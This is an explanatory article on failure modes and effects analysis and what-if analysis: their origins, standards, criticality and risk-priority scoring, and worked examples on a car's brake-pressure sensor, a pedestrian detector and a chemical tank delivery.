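# Failure modes and effects analysis and what-if analysis, and their use on AI components

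## What the two methods are and where they came from

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer or a small team lists a product's parts and the ways each could fail, then traces how each failure would affect the whole product and the people who use it. This is usually done while the product is still being designed. What-if analysis is looser. A team that knows the system asks questions such as "what if this valve sticks?" or "what if the driver ignores the warning?", and records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. Reliability and safety engineers have used both methods for decades on aircraft, cars and chemical plants, and some now apply them to systems that contain machine-learning models.

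In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera films the road, and a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on example images, marks the people in each frame. A controller determines whether to brake, and if so, a pump builds up pressure in the brake lines. A sensor in the line reports the pressure back to the controller. If corrosion in the sensor's ground contact raises its signal, the sensor reads higher than the true pressure. The controller can then cut the pump too early, so that the car slows too little and hits a pedestrian it should have stopped for.

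An engineer can start from the sensor, ask what happens if it reads high, and reach the collision in three steps. An investigator works backward from the collision to its possible causes. The controller may have called for braking but the brakes pressed too weakly, because of a worn pump, a leak or a sensor that read high. Or the controller may never have called for braking, possibly because the detector did not mark the pedestrian.

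Engineers call an analysis bottom-up when it goes from part failures to system effects, and top-down when it goes from system losses back to their causes. FMEA is bottom-up. It makes the team look at parts that nobody suspected, but it also produces many rows about failures that turn out to be harmless. Top-down work wastes less effort but covers only the losses that someone thought to name at the start. A what-if question can start from anything, such as a part, a driver's mistake, or low sun on a wet road.

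### Terms

A component is whatever the analysts choose to treat as one item, which may be the whole sensor or a single contact inside it. Its function is what the rest of the system needs from it, here a pressure reading within some tolerance. A fault is an abnormal condition in the component, such as the corrosion. A failure is the event in which the component stops performing its function, and a component can have a fault for years before it fails. The failure mode is how it fails ("reads high", "reads low", "no output"), and the effect is the result of that failure. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, in this case a car that brakes too weakly with somebody in front of it.

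The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-1629A, requires analysts to record a failure's effects at three levels: the local effect on the item itself, the effect at the next level up, and the end effect on the complete system. An effect in one analysis can be a failure mode or a cause in another. For example, "reads high" is an effect in the analysis of the contact, a failure mode in the analysis of the sensor, and a cause in the analysis of the controller. Separate teams can therefore analyse separate modules and join their results, provided that they describe the failures at the boundary in the same words.

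The standard also lets an analyst start with the functions of the whole system and work down through the levels, which the Department of Defense called a "top-down" approach. The term describes the order in which the analyst covers the levels, but each row of the worksheet still goes from a failure to its effect.

Another of its rules, which strongly affects what FMEA can find, is that the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. The exception is a failure that nobody would notice, for which the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do in combination with the first.

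### Origins and standards

The US armed forces set out failure modes and effects analysis in 1949, in MIL-P-1629. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that the literature disagrees about the year and the organisation, and that some authors credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The US military's own Reliability Analysis Center named the space agency NASA as the originator in *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993). NASA's contractors were using versions of the method by the early 1960s, and the agency issued a procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966.

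MIL-STD-1629A replaced two earlier military standards, one from 1974 for ships and one from 1977 for aeronautical equipment. The "criticality" in its title refers to a second step, in which the analyst ranks the failure modes by how severe and how probable they are. With that step included, the method is often called FMECA. The standard says that probably the greatest criticism of the method was its limited use in improving designs, because analysts worked too late and apart from the designers.

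By 1993, according to the Reliability Analysis Center, the vast majority of analyses followed this standard. The Department of Defense withdrew it in 1998 without replacing it, but it stayed in common use.

Civil industry wrote its own procedures. The body now called SAE International published one for aerospace in 1967. Ford brought the method into its car business in the 1970s, and in 1993 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors released a joint manual. *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995) explains how the three companies came to replace that manual with a revised one, numbered J1739, for both product designs and manufacturing processes. The current J1739, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), has the status "stabilized" and was last revised in 2021.

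A process FMEA analyses the steps of a process rather than the parts of a product. The standard worksheet is easy to adapt for this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance suggests a similar form for reviewing an operation, with columns for the operation, the deviation, the consequence and the correcting action.

The scope of failure modes and effects analysis has widened over time. In 1980 the Department of Defense excluded software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published an international standard on the method since 1985, and the third edition, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), applies to hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces between them. The standard is generic and gives no specific guidance for safety work.

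The newest general standard is SAE International's SAE1025, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (January 2026). It includes separate types of analysis for design, software, product support and processes, and a quantitative criticality analysis for when the team can calculate or estimate failure rates. The US military planned to adopt it in July 2026, 28 years after cancelling its own standard.

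What-if analysis developed separately, in the chemical industry, and its beginnings are harder to date. Experienced staff questioned a plant's design or walked round the plant itself, and the practice spread between companies without a founding document like the one of 1949. It gained official standing in the United States in 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to analyse their hazards. What-if analysis is first on the agency's list of acceptable methods, which also includes FMEA.

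The two methods still reflect their different origins. A military buyer of equipment has a parts list and wants to know about every item on it. In a chemical plant, an operator can cause a disaster by opening two working valves in the wrong order, and a part-by-part review may miss this.

### Three neighbouring methods

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and breaks it down through AND and OR gates into combinations of simpler failures. An analyst who knows the probability of each simpler failure, and how the failures depend on one another, can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

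In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. Each combination that makes sense, such as "no flow", is a deviation, and the team works out its causes and consequences.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with the losses to avoid and draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. The analyst then asks when it would be unsafe to give each command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. This can reveal possible accidents in which no part breaks.

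### Random, systematic and statistical failures

The corroded contact is a random failure. In a large fleet, some contacts will corrode every month. Nobody can predict which ones, but engineers can count the cases and state a rate, such as failures per million hours of operation. Replacing the connector restores the function.

A software bug behaves differently. Suppose the controller stores pressure in a number format too small for the highest values, so that in a very hard stop the stored value wraps round to almost zero. Every car with that software version has the defect, and the error occurs whenever the pressure gets that high. This is a systematic failure, which comes from the design, specification or training and recurs whenever the triggering condition does. Replacing the controller with an identical one would not fix it. A failure rate per hour would measure how often drivers brake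 that hard.

The pedestrian detector adds a third kind of failure, which is statistical. At night it misses some of the people in front of the car, though nothing in it has worn out and no line of code is wrong in the way that the number format was. It is working as built, because its builders made a model that is right on most inputs. This kind of failure can only be described as a rate over a stated set of inputs.

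The detector's miss rate depends heavily on the stated set. Suppose the detector misses 2 of every 1,000 pedestrians by day and 30 of every 1,000 by night. A car that meets nine-tenths of its pedestrians by day will miss 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 per 1,000. A car with the same detector that meets half of them at night will miss 16 per 1,000, more than three times as many. Engineers call this mix of conditions and inputs the operational profile. Connectors have one too, since salt and damp speed up corrosion. Reliability handbooks provide correction factors for the environment of an electronic part, but none provides them for a pedestrian detector.

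The border between statistical and systematic failures is not sharp. Most detectors give the same output each time they receive the same image, so any single miss would recur if the image did. The miss differs from a bug because nobody can write down the condition that triggers it. If engineers later discover that the detector misses people in wheelchairs because the training images contained hardly any, they can treat those misses, which have a known trigger and a possible remedy, as systematic.

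### What the method assumes about a part

FMEA never confined itself to wear and chance damage. The 1980 definition of a failure cause includes design defects and the misuse of parts alongside physical and chemical processes. The published numbers, however, describe components that engineers can buy, count and take apart. For the failure rates of electronic parts the Department of Defense sent analysts to a handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. For the way in which those failures divide among modes they could turn to the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (1991), which has entries such as these:

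| Item | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| Connector | open circuit 0.61, poor or intermittent contact 0.23, short circuit 0.16 |
| Brake | excessive wear 0.56, leaking 0.23, scored 0.11, corroded 0.05, loose 0.05 |
| Alarm | false indication 0.48, failure to operate on demand 0.29, spurious operation 0.18, degraded alarm 0.05 |
| Computer system | hardware failure 0.57, software failure 0.43 |

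These are shares of an item's failures, not rates. To get the rate for one mode, the analyst multiplies its share by the item's failure rate. If a connector fails once in ten million hours (an illustrative figure), it fails open about once in 16 million hours.

The table looks more reliable than the data behind it. The Reliability Analysis Center gave every data source equal weight, regardless of how many failures each covered, partly because it trusted many of the largest collections less. It also removed whatever it did not consider a usable failure mode and scaled up the rest. For one family of simple digital chips, it reduced seven recorded kinds of failure to three: output stuck high, open circuit and short circuit. One of the four it dropped was "erroneous output", at 2.5 per cent. That omission matters little for a logic chip, but erroneous output is the main concern with a pedestrian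 detector. The entry for computer systems does not help either, because it groups all software failures into one mode.

The 1980 standard has a checklist of typical conditions for items that no table covers: the item operates too early, does not operate when it should, works intermittently, does not stop when it should, loses its output, or gives a degraded one. A missed pedestrian fits at least two of these conditions, but they don't help an engineer say which pedestrians will be missed or how often.

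Engineers developed FMEA for parts like the connector, which have a short list of failure modes and a known rate for each. Not every step needs both. Analysts can trace a high pressure reading to a collision without a failure rate. They need rates to rank that collision against other effects, although the Reliability Analysis Center allowed analysts without them to sort the modes into frequency levels by judgement. The detector has no published list of failure modes, and its error rate varies with the streets and the time of day. Which steps of an FMEA need the short list and the known rates, and what could replace them when the part is a trained model?

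## Carrying out an FMEA on an ordinary part

The brake-pressure sensor suits FMEA well. The team that analyses it needs members from several departments, since the engineer who designed the sensor may not know what the controller does with a wrong reading.

### Boundary and functions

The team first decides what counts as the sensor. It might include only the housing and the electronics inside, or also the connector, the ground contact and the wire to the controller. Either choice works if another analysis covers the parts left out. Sometimes the sensor team and the controller team each assume that the other is analyzing the wiring, and they discover the mistake when a test car develops a fault, such as the corroded ground contact, that is on nobody's worksheet. Block diagrams help prevent this. The Department of Defense required two, one showing how the parts of the system act on each other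 and one showing which functions depend on which.

The team also chooses how finely to divide the system. A worksheet with a row for every way each resistor inside the sensor can fail becomes very long, and most of its rows end in the same wrong pressure reading. A single row for the whole braking system, "brakes too weakly", doesn't show a designer what to change. The Department of Defense told contractors to go down to the lowest level at which a failure could kill or severely injure someone or cause major damage. For items whose failure would do less harm, they could stop at the level where a mechanic would repair or replace them. The department also considered a rougher analysis that was ready in time for a design decision more valuable than a finer one that came late.

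Next the team writes down the sensor's functions, with limits that define exactly when it has failed. For example, the sensor "reports the pressure in the line to within 3 bar, and no more than 20 milliseconds late" (illustrative figures). "Measures brake pressure" would be too vague. If the team left out the time limit, it would have no reason to count a correct but late reading as a failure, and the analysis would have no row for it.

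### Failure modes

The team then asks how each output of the pressure sensor could break those limits. The 1980 checklist of typical failure conditions can help. The team might list five failure modes: no signal, a high reading, a low reading, a reading stuck at one value, and a late reading.

Teams often confuse modes with causes. For example, they may enter "corrosion" in the failure mode column, but corrosion is a cause that can make the sensor read high, read low or go silent, and each of these affects the car differently. "Sensor fault" is too broad because it covers all five modes. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, passes on the advice to describe each mode with a noun and a verb, so that readers know what fails and what it does.

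Manufacturers publish lists of failure modes for some parts. Texas Instruments' *Failure Mode Distribution (FMD)* (2021), for a temperature-sensor chip used in cars, attributes 15 per cent of failures to communication errors, 20 per cent to an out-of-specification offset and 25 per cent to an out-of-specification gain. An offset error adds the same amount to every reading, while a gain error grows with the quantity measured. The company estimated these shares from lists in safety standards, the size and complexity of the chip's circuits, and engineering judgement, rather than from counts of chips returned as faulty. The shares exclude failures from misuse or overstress.

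### Effects, causes and existing controls

For each failure mode, the team traces the effect on the sensor, then on the controller, then on the car. The sensor is so simple that the local effect is often the same as the failure mode. The timing of the failure can matter more. If the sensor sticks while the car is parked, it will keep reporting zero pressure, and the controller will run the pump for too long in the next emergency. If it sticks at a high reading halfway through a stop, the controller will cut the pump too early. A careful team would give these two cases separate rows instead of a single row for "stuck".

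The hardest choice at this step is how much help to assume from the rest of the system. The Department of Defense told analysts to judge severity by the worst potential consequence and, when analysing a safety device or a back-up, to assume the conditions that made it necessary. Automatic emergency braking is a back-up for the driver, so the team has to assume that a pedestrian is in the road and the driver has not reacted. It therefore can't enter "no effect, the driver will brake". If the effects column for a safety system is full of entries like "none" or "slight degradation", the team has probably not assumed those conditions.

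Most failure modes have several causes. The sensor may read high because of a corroded ground contact, ageing electronics or a calibration error at the factory, and each cause needs a different remedy. A team that lists only the most obvious cause can fix that one and wrongly conclude that it has dealt with the failure mode.

Beside each cause, the team records only the controls that already exist, because counting one that is only planned would make the car look safer than it is. A sealed connector is a prevention control, which makes the cause less likely, while a software check that compares the reading with a known value is a detection control. The Department of Defense also wanted to know what the operator would see (a normal, abnormal or false indication) and what would happen if the operator responded wrongly. When the sensor reads high, the driver sees a normal dashboard unless a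 software check catches the error.

The entries and ratings in this worksheet are illustrative. S, O and D are the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, each from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A higher D means the car's own checks are more likely to miss the failure.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the controller | Effect on the car | Existing control | S / O / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
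| No signal | broken wire | has no pressure reading | emergency braking switches off and the driver gets a warning | time-out check | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Reads high | corroded ground contact | cuts the pump too early | brakes too weakly and may hit the pedestrian | must read zero when the brakes are off | 9 / 2 / 3 |
| Reads low | ageing electronics | runs the pump too long | brakes too hard and the car behind may hit it | must read zero when the brakes are off | 7 / 2 / 3 |
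| Stuck | frozen output circuit | cannot see the pressure change | brakes too weakly or too hard | must rise when the driver brakes | 9 / 2 / 5 |
| Late | debris in the inlet | acts on an old reading | pressure overshoots and drops, so the car takes longer to stop | none | 7 / 2 / 9 |

Tessie's *DPB_a052_PSIDTimeOut*, an entry in a public list of Tesla alerts, describes a fault that closely matches the "no signal" row. In recent Model Y cars, the alert appears when a pressure sensor in the braking system sends no identification for four seconds. The car warns the driver that power assistance is reduced and braking may take more effort, and a hydraulic back-up adds force when the driver presses the pedal. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 55 metres in four seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a dashboard warning, but a controller in the middle of an emergency stop would have to detect the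 missing signal much sooner.

### Ranking with failure rates

If the team has failure rates, it can calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

- λ (lambda) is the part's failure rate, usually in failures per million hours.
- α (alpha) is the failure mode's share of those failures. If the team has listed every mode, the shares add up to one.
- β (beta) is the probability that the effect in question follows, given that the part has failed in this mode.
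- t is the operating time.

Suppose the sensor fails twice per million hours, 30 per cent of its failures are high readings, and the car runs for 10,000 hours. The team assumes an emergency and sets β at 0.5, meaning that weak braking would end in a collision half the time if the car had to stop for a pedestrian. The criticality number is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 10,000 = 0.003, or 3 such failures expected per 1,000 cars. There would be far fewer collisions than this, because most cars seldom or never face such an emergency while the fault is present.

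For an item with several modes, the analyst adds up the criticality numbers within each severity category. In a worked example from the Department of Defense, a part has a basic failure rate of 0.10 per million hours. Correction factors of 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality raise the rate to 7.2. Two of the part's modes fall into the second-highest severity category, and they account for 30% and 20% of its failures. With β at 0.5 and an operating time of one hour, their criticality numbers are 1.08 and 0.72 per million, so the part's total for that category is 1.80. The remaining half of its failures belong to the lowest category, so the analyst counts them separately.

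The failure rate in that example depends heavily on the environment factor, and β is even less certain. The Department of Defense left β to the analyst's judgement and offered four bands: 1 for an actual loss, between 0.10 and 1 for a probable one, above 0 and up to 0.10 for a possible one, and 0 for no effect. Two analysts could agree that a loss is "probable" and still produce criticality numbers that differ almost tenfold, so the department advised using the numbers only to rank failures.

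Analysts without failure rates can assign each failure mode one of five frequency levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and plot it on a grid against severity. The levels are easy to misread because they are based on the mode's share of an overall probability of failure. A mode with more than 20 per cent of that probability counts as "frequent". If the team takes the sensor's own failures as the total, "reads high" has a 30 per cent share and counts as "frequent", although it would affect only about 6 sensors in 1,000 over 10,000 hours.

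### Adding the car's own checks

A car can survive many sensor failures if it detects them in time. Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), which engineers at the safety consultancy exida developed from the late 1980s, includes this detection in the calculation. For each failure mode, the analyst estimates the diagnostic coverage, the fraction of failures that automatic checks will catch. The rate of undetected failures is then α × λ × (1 − coverage).

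For the brake-pressure sensor, with illustrative shares and coverages, the calculation looks like this:

| Failure mode | Share (α) | Failures per billion hours | Coverage | Undetected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.40 | 800 | 99% | 8 |
| Reads high | 0.30 | 600 | 90% | 60 |
| Reads low | 0.15 | 300 | 90% | 30 |
| Stuck | 0.10 | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Late | 0.05 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
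| All modes | 1.00 | 2,000 | 86% | 278 |

The most common failure mode, no signal, adds the least to the total of undetected failures because a missing signal is easy to notice. The rarest mode, a late reading, adds the most, so an engineer who looked only at failure rates would work on these modes in the wrong order.

Each coverage figure should have a reason. The zero check finds a ground contact fault that shifts all the sensor's readings upward, because the sensor then reports pressure when there is none. It misses a gain error, which gives a correct reading at zero and a wrong one under pressure. Chip makers supply workbooks to help with these estimates. Texas Instruments (2022) provides one for an in-car network chip that lets the user choose diagnostics for each block of the circuit and fills in the coverage claimed for each choice. A single check often covers several modes.

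Another common check compares two sensors that measure the same quantity. *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals* describes a statistical way to calculate the coverage of this check, and mentions steering torque and throttle position as typical uses. A second brake-pressure sensor could reveal a gain error, a stuck reading or a delayed reading, none of which the zero check can find.

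Detection helps only if the car then responds safely and quickly enough. If the controller ignores the faulty sensor and still brakes adequately, 90 per cent coverage cuts the criticality number for "reads high" from 0.003 to 0.0003. If the controller switches emergency braking off, pedestrians lose that protection until the driver has the car repaired. The analyst must also avoid counting the same check twice, once in the coverage and again in a low value of β.

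### The risk priority number

Car makers have traditionally ranked failures without failure rates. A team uses rating tables to score each row from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) from 1 to 1,000. An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, and a single number makes them easy to sort.

In the worksheet, "reads high" has an RPN of 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Suppose the pump's worksheet also has a row for an annoying whine, which is common but harmless, with an RPN of 3 × 6 × 4 = 72. A team that works in order of RPN will address the whine before a failure that could kill a pedestrian. Raising the severity of the high reading to the maximum of 10 would not change the order, since its RPN would still be 60.

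The trouble comes from multiplying ordinal ratings, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are. An occurrence of 6 is worse than an occurrence of 2, but it does not mean three times as many failures. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numerical labels. If the severity table had given a minor annoyance a 2 instead of a 3, the order of the severities would be unchanged, but the whining pump would score 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 and fall below the sensor.

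Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, makes the same objection in terms of measurement scales. Multiplication is only meaningful on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Temperatures in degrees Celsius have equal steps but no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. FMEA ratings have neither, and Wheeler, a statistician, calls their product "nonsense squared". The objection does not apply to the criticality formula, because probabilities, failure rates and hours all have true zeros.

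The RPN is also much coarser than its range suggests. The three ratings have 1,000 possible combinations but, as Wheeler points out, only 120 distinct products. Up to 24 combinations share a single value. Fifteen combinations give 360, which is higher than the RPNs of 862 others. A dangerous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, but that the maker has a fair chance of catching during design, gets the same 360 as an equally common flaw in fit and finish that nobody can catch at that stage. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method well documented and easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

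Several readers of Wheeler's column defended the RPN. One used it to assign resources and monitor changes, and argued that it works if a company defines its ratings clearly and applies them consistently. Another thought the debate about scoring was a distraction, because badly defined failure modes and causes would spoil any ranking. The second point is fair, but the arithmetic is still flawed, because even consistent ratings would rank the whining pump above the sensor.

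Wheeler would keep the three ratings and write them side by side as a code, with severity first. The sensor's 9-2-3 then comes before the pump's 3-6-4, and no two different combinations share a code. A reader objected that 8-1-1 comes before 7-9-9, so a slightly more severe failure that almost never happens outranks one that happens constantly and escapes every check.

The car industry knew about the problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. SAE International played down fixed RPN thresholds in its 2009 edition of J1739. Barsalou reports that some customers nevertheless required their suppliers to bring every RPN below a set value.

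### Action Priority

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and the VDA, its German counterpart, published a joint handbook. Until then, suppliers had often written separate analyses for American and German customers. The handbook introduced new rating tables and replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up the three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. SAE International added the method to J1739 in 2021 but allowed users to keep the RPN.

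Barsalou condensed the table into a grid. For severities of 9 and 10, it reads:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a High rating, the team must improve the design or record why the existing controls are enough. For a Medium rating, the team should do one or the other. For a Low rating, the team may act but doesn't have to. Action Priority ranks the need for action and does not measure the size of the risk.

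The table uses only the order of the ratings, so Wheeler's objection to multiplying them no longer applies. It also gives severity the most weight. Ratings of 10, 6 and 2 have the same RPN (120) as ratings of 2, 6 and 10, but Barsalou notes that the table rates the dangerous failure High and the barely noticeable one Low. A failure with an RPN of 72 (9, 4 and 2) can be High, while one with an RPN of 210 (3, 7 and 10) can be Low.

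However, the table rates both the sensor (9-2-3) and the whining pump (3-6-4) Low. This replaces the wrong order with a tie, so a team with time for only one of them must choose by some other means. Large groups of ties are unavoidable with only three classes. In Barsalou's grid, 322 of the 1,000 combinations are High, 210 are Medium and 468 are Low.

A one-point change in a rating can also move a row of the table straight from Low to High, as happens when the occurrence rises from 3 to 4 with a severity of 9 and a detection rating of 3. Teams are often unsure between those two occurrence ratings, so they can end up with either no duty to act or the strongest one. An occurrence of 1 makes every failure Low, regardless of its severity or how hard it is to detect. Of the 200 combinations with a severity of 9 or 10, 36 are Low, though all of them would have required attention under the older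 rule.

Some companies hoped that the new method would save work. Barsalou tested this with 10,000 simulated sets of ratings and found that 3,199 were High under the new method, whereas 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. A company that acted only on High rows would have far fewer actions to take, but one that also acted on Medium rows would have about as many as before. The ratings were spread evenly over all the combinations, so these counts describe the two scoring systems and not any real product. Barsalou used the cut-off of 100 only to make the comparison possible and advises against using one in practice.

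The handbook also added a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, which separately rates how well cars in use detect failures. This addresses a weakness in many automotive FMEAs, where the detection rating describes how well tests will find a problem before the car goes on sale. Thorough testing can result in a good rating even if the finished car has no way of detecting that its sensor has failed.

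### Acting and rating again

The team can address a row by lowering any of its three ratings. A better seal on the connector makes the fault rarer and lowers the occurrence rating. A second sensor makes the fault easier to notice and lowers the detection rating. To lower the severity rating, the designers usually have to change the concept, for example by letting the controller judge the braking by how fast the car is slowing down, so that a wrong pressure reading no longer weakens the braking. Barsalou gives a non-engineering example of a university that used an FMEA to plan student housing and was worried about the cost of later renovations. It changed the plans to interior rooms with easily altered layouts, and the severity rating fell from 7 to 3.

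Each action needs a responsible person and a deadline. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a summary from the German association's quality management centre, also includes confirming that the action has worked. For the second sensor, engineers could feed a false signal into one channel and measure how long the controller takes to detect it. If the controller detects it reliably, the team might lower the detection rating for "stuck" from 5 to 2 and for "late" from 9 to 2. The RPNs would fall from 90 to 36 and from 126 to 28, and both rows would go from Medium to Low.

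Lowering a rating is much easier than improving a car, so a team under pressure to get below a threshold can decide that a 5 was really a 4. In a 2020 list of corrections to their handbook, AIAG and VDA clarified that if the team takes no action, the risk and the Action Priority stay the same. In the 1980 standard, a change counted as corrective action only once someone had implemented and validated it. A reviewer should be concerned if the ratings on a worksheet improve while the design and the test results stay the same.

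After a design change, the team has to repeat the analysis for the parts that changed. The second sensor can also fail. If it drifts, the two readings will disagree even though the original sensor is working correctly, and the controller may switch off emergency braking unnecessarily. The team therefore has to add a row for drift in the second sensor to the FMEA table.

### The assumptions behind the worksheet

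The calculations above assume that the team can list all the failure modes. If the team had missed late readings, which no check can detect, the analyst would have scaled up the other four shares to add up to one. The estimate of undetected failures would then have been 187 per billion hours instead of 278, about a third too low.

Multiplying the failure rate λ by the operating time t assumes that the rate is constant, which is reasonable for many electronic parts during their useful life. Corrosion failures become more likely with age, so a rate measured on cars that have been through two winters will be too low for cars that have been through ten. Engineers can deal with this by setting a replacement age or using separate rates for separate periods, because they know what is changing and roughly how fast.

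The third assumption is that only one thing goes wrong at a time, which keeps the work manageable. A worksheet with 500 failure modes has 124,750 possible pairs, and no team could discuss them all. The exception for failures that nobody would notice and the rule about back-ups bring some of the most important pairs back into the analysis. But the analyst has to recognise these cases, and working row by row makes some of them hard to see. Suppose the engineers connect the second pressure sensor to the same ground contact as the first. In the worksheet, each sensor's high reading has a good detection rating, because the other sensor will disagree with it. When the shared contact corrodes, both sensors read high by the same amount, so they still agree, and the controller cuts the pump too early.

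## Carrying out a what-if analysis

A team filling in a worksheet row by row can miss the shared ground contact, but somebody in the room might ask, "What if both sensors are wrong at the same time?" A delivery to a chemical storage tank shows how a what-if team collects and answers such questions.

Suppose a plant keeps strong bleach (sodium hypochlorite solution) in an outdoor tank. When a tanker truck arrives, an operator unlocks the cap on the bleach fill line, and the driver connects a hose and opens the valves. An identical fill line for sulfuric acid is half a metre away. If acid gets into the bleach, the mixture gives off chlorine, a toxic gas.

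### The team and its documents

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide to the structured version of the method, recommends a team of four to eight, including a leader and a recorder. Some members should know the equipment and others should have experience running it. For the bleach tank, the team might consist of the engineer responsible for the fill lines, two operators, a maintenance technician and a truck driver. Drivers carry out half of the delivery, but they are easy to forget because they work for another company.

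The US process safety rule of 1992 (29 CFR 1910.119) requires plants that hold more than set amounts of certain chemicals to analyse the hazards. The current text, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee who knows the process, and one must know the method of analysis. The employer can choose what-if analysis, FMEA or another accepted method, as long as it suits the process.

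The employer must also compile written information before the analysis begins, including flow diagrams, safe limits for temperature and pressure, the design of the relief and shut-off systems, and the dangers of accidentally mixing chemicals. For the bleach tank, the information on mixing matters most. The leader adds accident reports and operating procedures.

The team then sets the boundaries. "Filling the tank", from the truck's arrival to its departure, is a manageable section. The Ministry of Defence recommends smaller sections for unusually hazardous materials, complex controls or severe potential consequences. The team also writes down what should normally happen, such as the truck delivering 8 cubic metres of bleach at 400 litres per minute (illustrative figures).

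### Asking and answering the questions

The leader names a topic, such as operating errors, and invites questions. The Ministry of Defence advises the team to collect as many as possible before answering any, because a long discussion of one question can make people forget the next. When the team has no more questions, the recorder reads them out one at a time. For each, the team works out what would happen, which existing safeguards would prevent it or limit the harm, and whether those safeguards are enough. If they aren't, the team writes a recommendation.

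These rows are for an illustrative plant. Log sheets don't normally have the first column, which shows where each question starts.

| Starting point | What if... | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | the driver connects an acid hose to the bleach line? | chlorine escapes from the tank | the operator unlocks only the correct line | make the wrong connection physically impossible |
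| Procedure | the operator leaves before the driver connects the hose? | nobody checks the connection | written instructions to stay | require both people to sign before the valve opens |
| Part | the level gauge sticks? | the tank overflows | the operator checks the free space beforehand | stop the flow automatically when the tank is full |
| Part | the hose bursts? | bleach sprays the driver | hose inspections, protective clothing | allow staff to stop the flow from a safe distance |
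| Surroundings | wind carries gas to the control room? | operators must leave their controls | none | keep outside gas out of the room |
| Part | the pump runs dry? | the pump wears and the delivery stops | the driver watches the flow | none |

The recommendations state what the plant needs to achieve, and the engineers decide on the design. An experienced leader may start with the worst consequences, since one good recommendation can resolve several questions, but the team still has to answer the remaining questions.

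The last row would be very different for another chemical. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Airgas Investigation Report* (2017) describes two explosions, in California in 1980 and in the Netherlands in 2001, while workers were filling trailers with nitrous oxide. In both cases the pump ran dry, and a dry pump can produce enough heat to make nitrous oxide decompose explosively. A team that copied "the delivery stops" from the bleach tank's log sheet would miss this hazard.

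After the last topic, the leader asks whether anyone can think of anything else. The team stops when it has answered every question and nobody has another. Silence may mean that the team has covered everything, or only that someone who would have raised another question is absent. A reviewer will also find it hard to tell which, because, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges, a what-if analysis has no formal structure to audit against. In an FMEA, the reviewer can compare the worksheet with the parts list.

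The team then ranks its recommendations for management. Under the process safety rule, the employer must schedule the resulting actions, tell affected workers about them and document how it resolved each recommendation. A team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

### Free questions, checklists and SWIFT

In a free what-if analysis, the questions come entirely from the team's experience. This needs little preparation, but the result depends heavily on who attends. A checklist contains lessons other people learned from earlier accidents, though a team that only ticks off a list will not discover anything new. Many teams therefore combine the two.

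The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) organises the questions under prepared prompts. The original version, for the process industries, has ten categories:

- material problems
- external effects or influences
- operating errors and other human factors
- analytical or sampling errors
- equipment or instrument malfunction
- process upsets of unspecified origin
- utility failures
- integrity failure or loss of containment
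- emergency operations
- environmental release

For the bleach tank, "analytical or sampling errors" might lead someone to ask what happens if the truck's contents do not match its paperwork. "Emergency operations" might prompt them to ask whether operators can reach their respirators. *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* describes a version with shorter guide words, such as "timing" and "amount". "Timing" could lead someone to ask what happens if a truck arrives during a shift change.

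The Ministry of Defence wants the team to brainstorm each category before consulting the checklist, so that people don't rely on it as a "cheat sheet". Its advice on who may see the list beforehand is contradictory. In one passage it tells the leader to circulate the list to the whole team for review, and in another it says to keep the list from the experts who will be brainstorming. The second instruction fits the purpose better, and somebody outside the session could review the list.

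SWIFT is faster than HAZOP because it examines whole systems or subsystems instead of going through them item by item. For the most hazardous or complex sections, the Ministry of Defence suggests switching to HAZOP, which is more likely to find failures that are not obvious.

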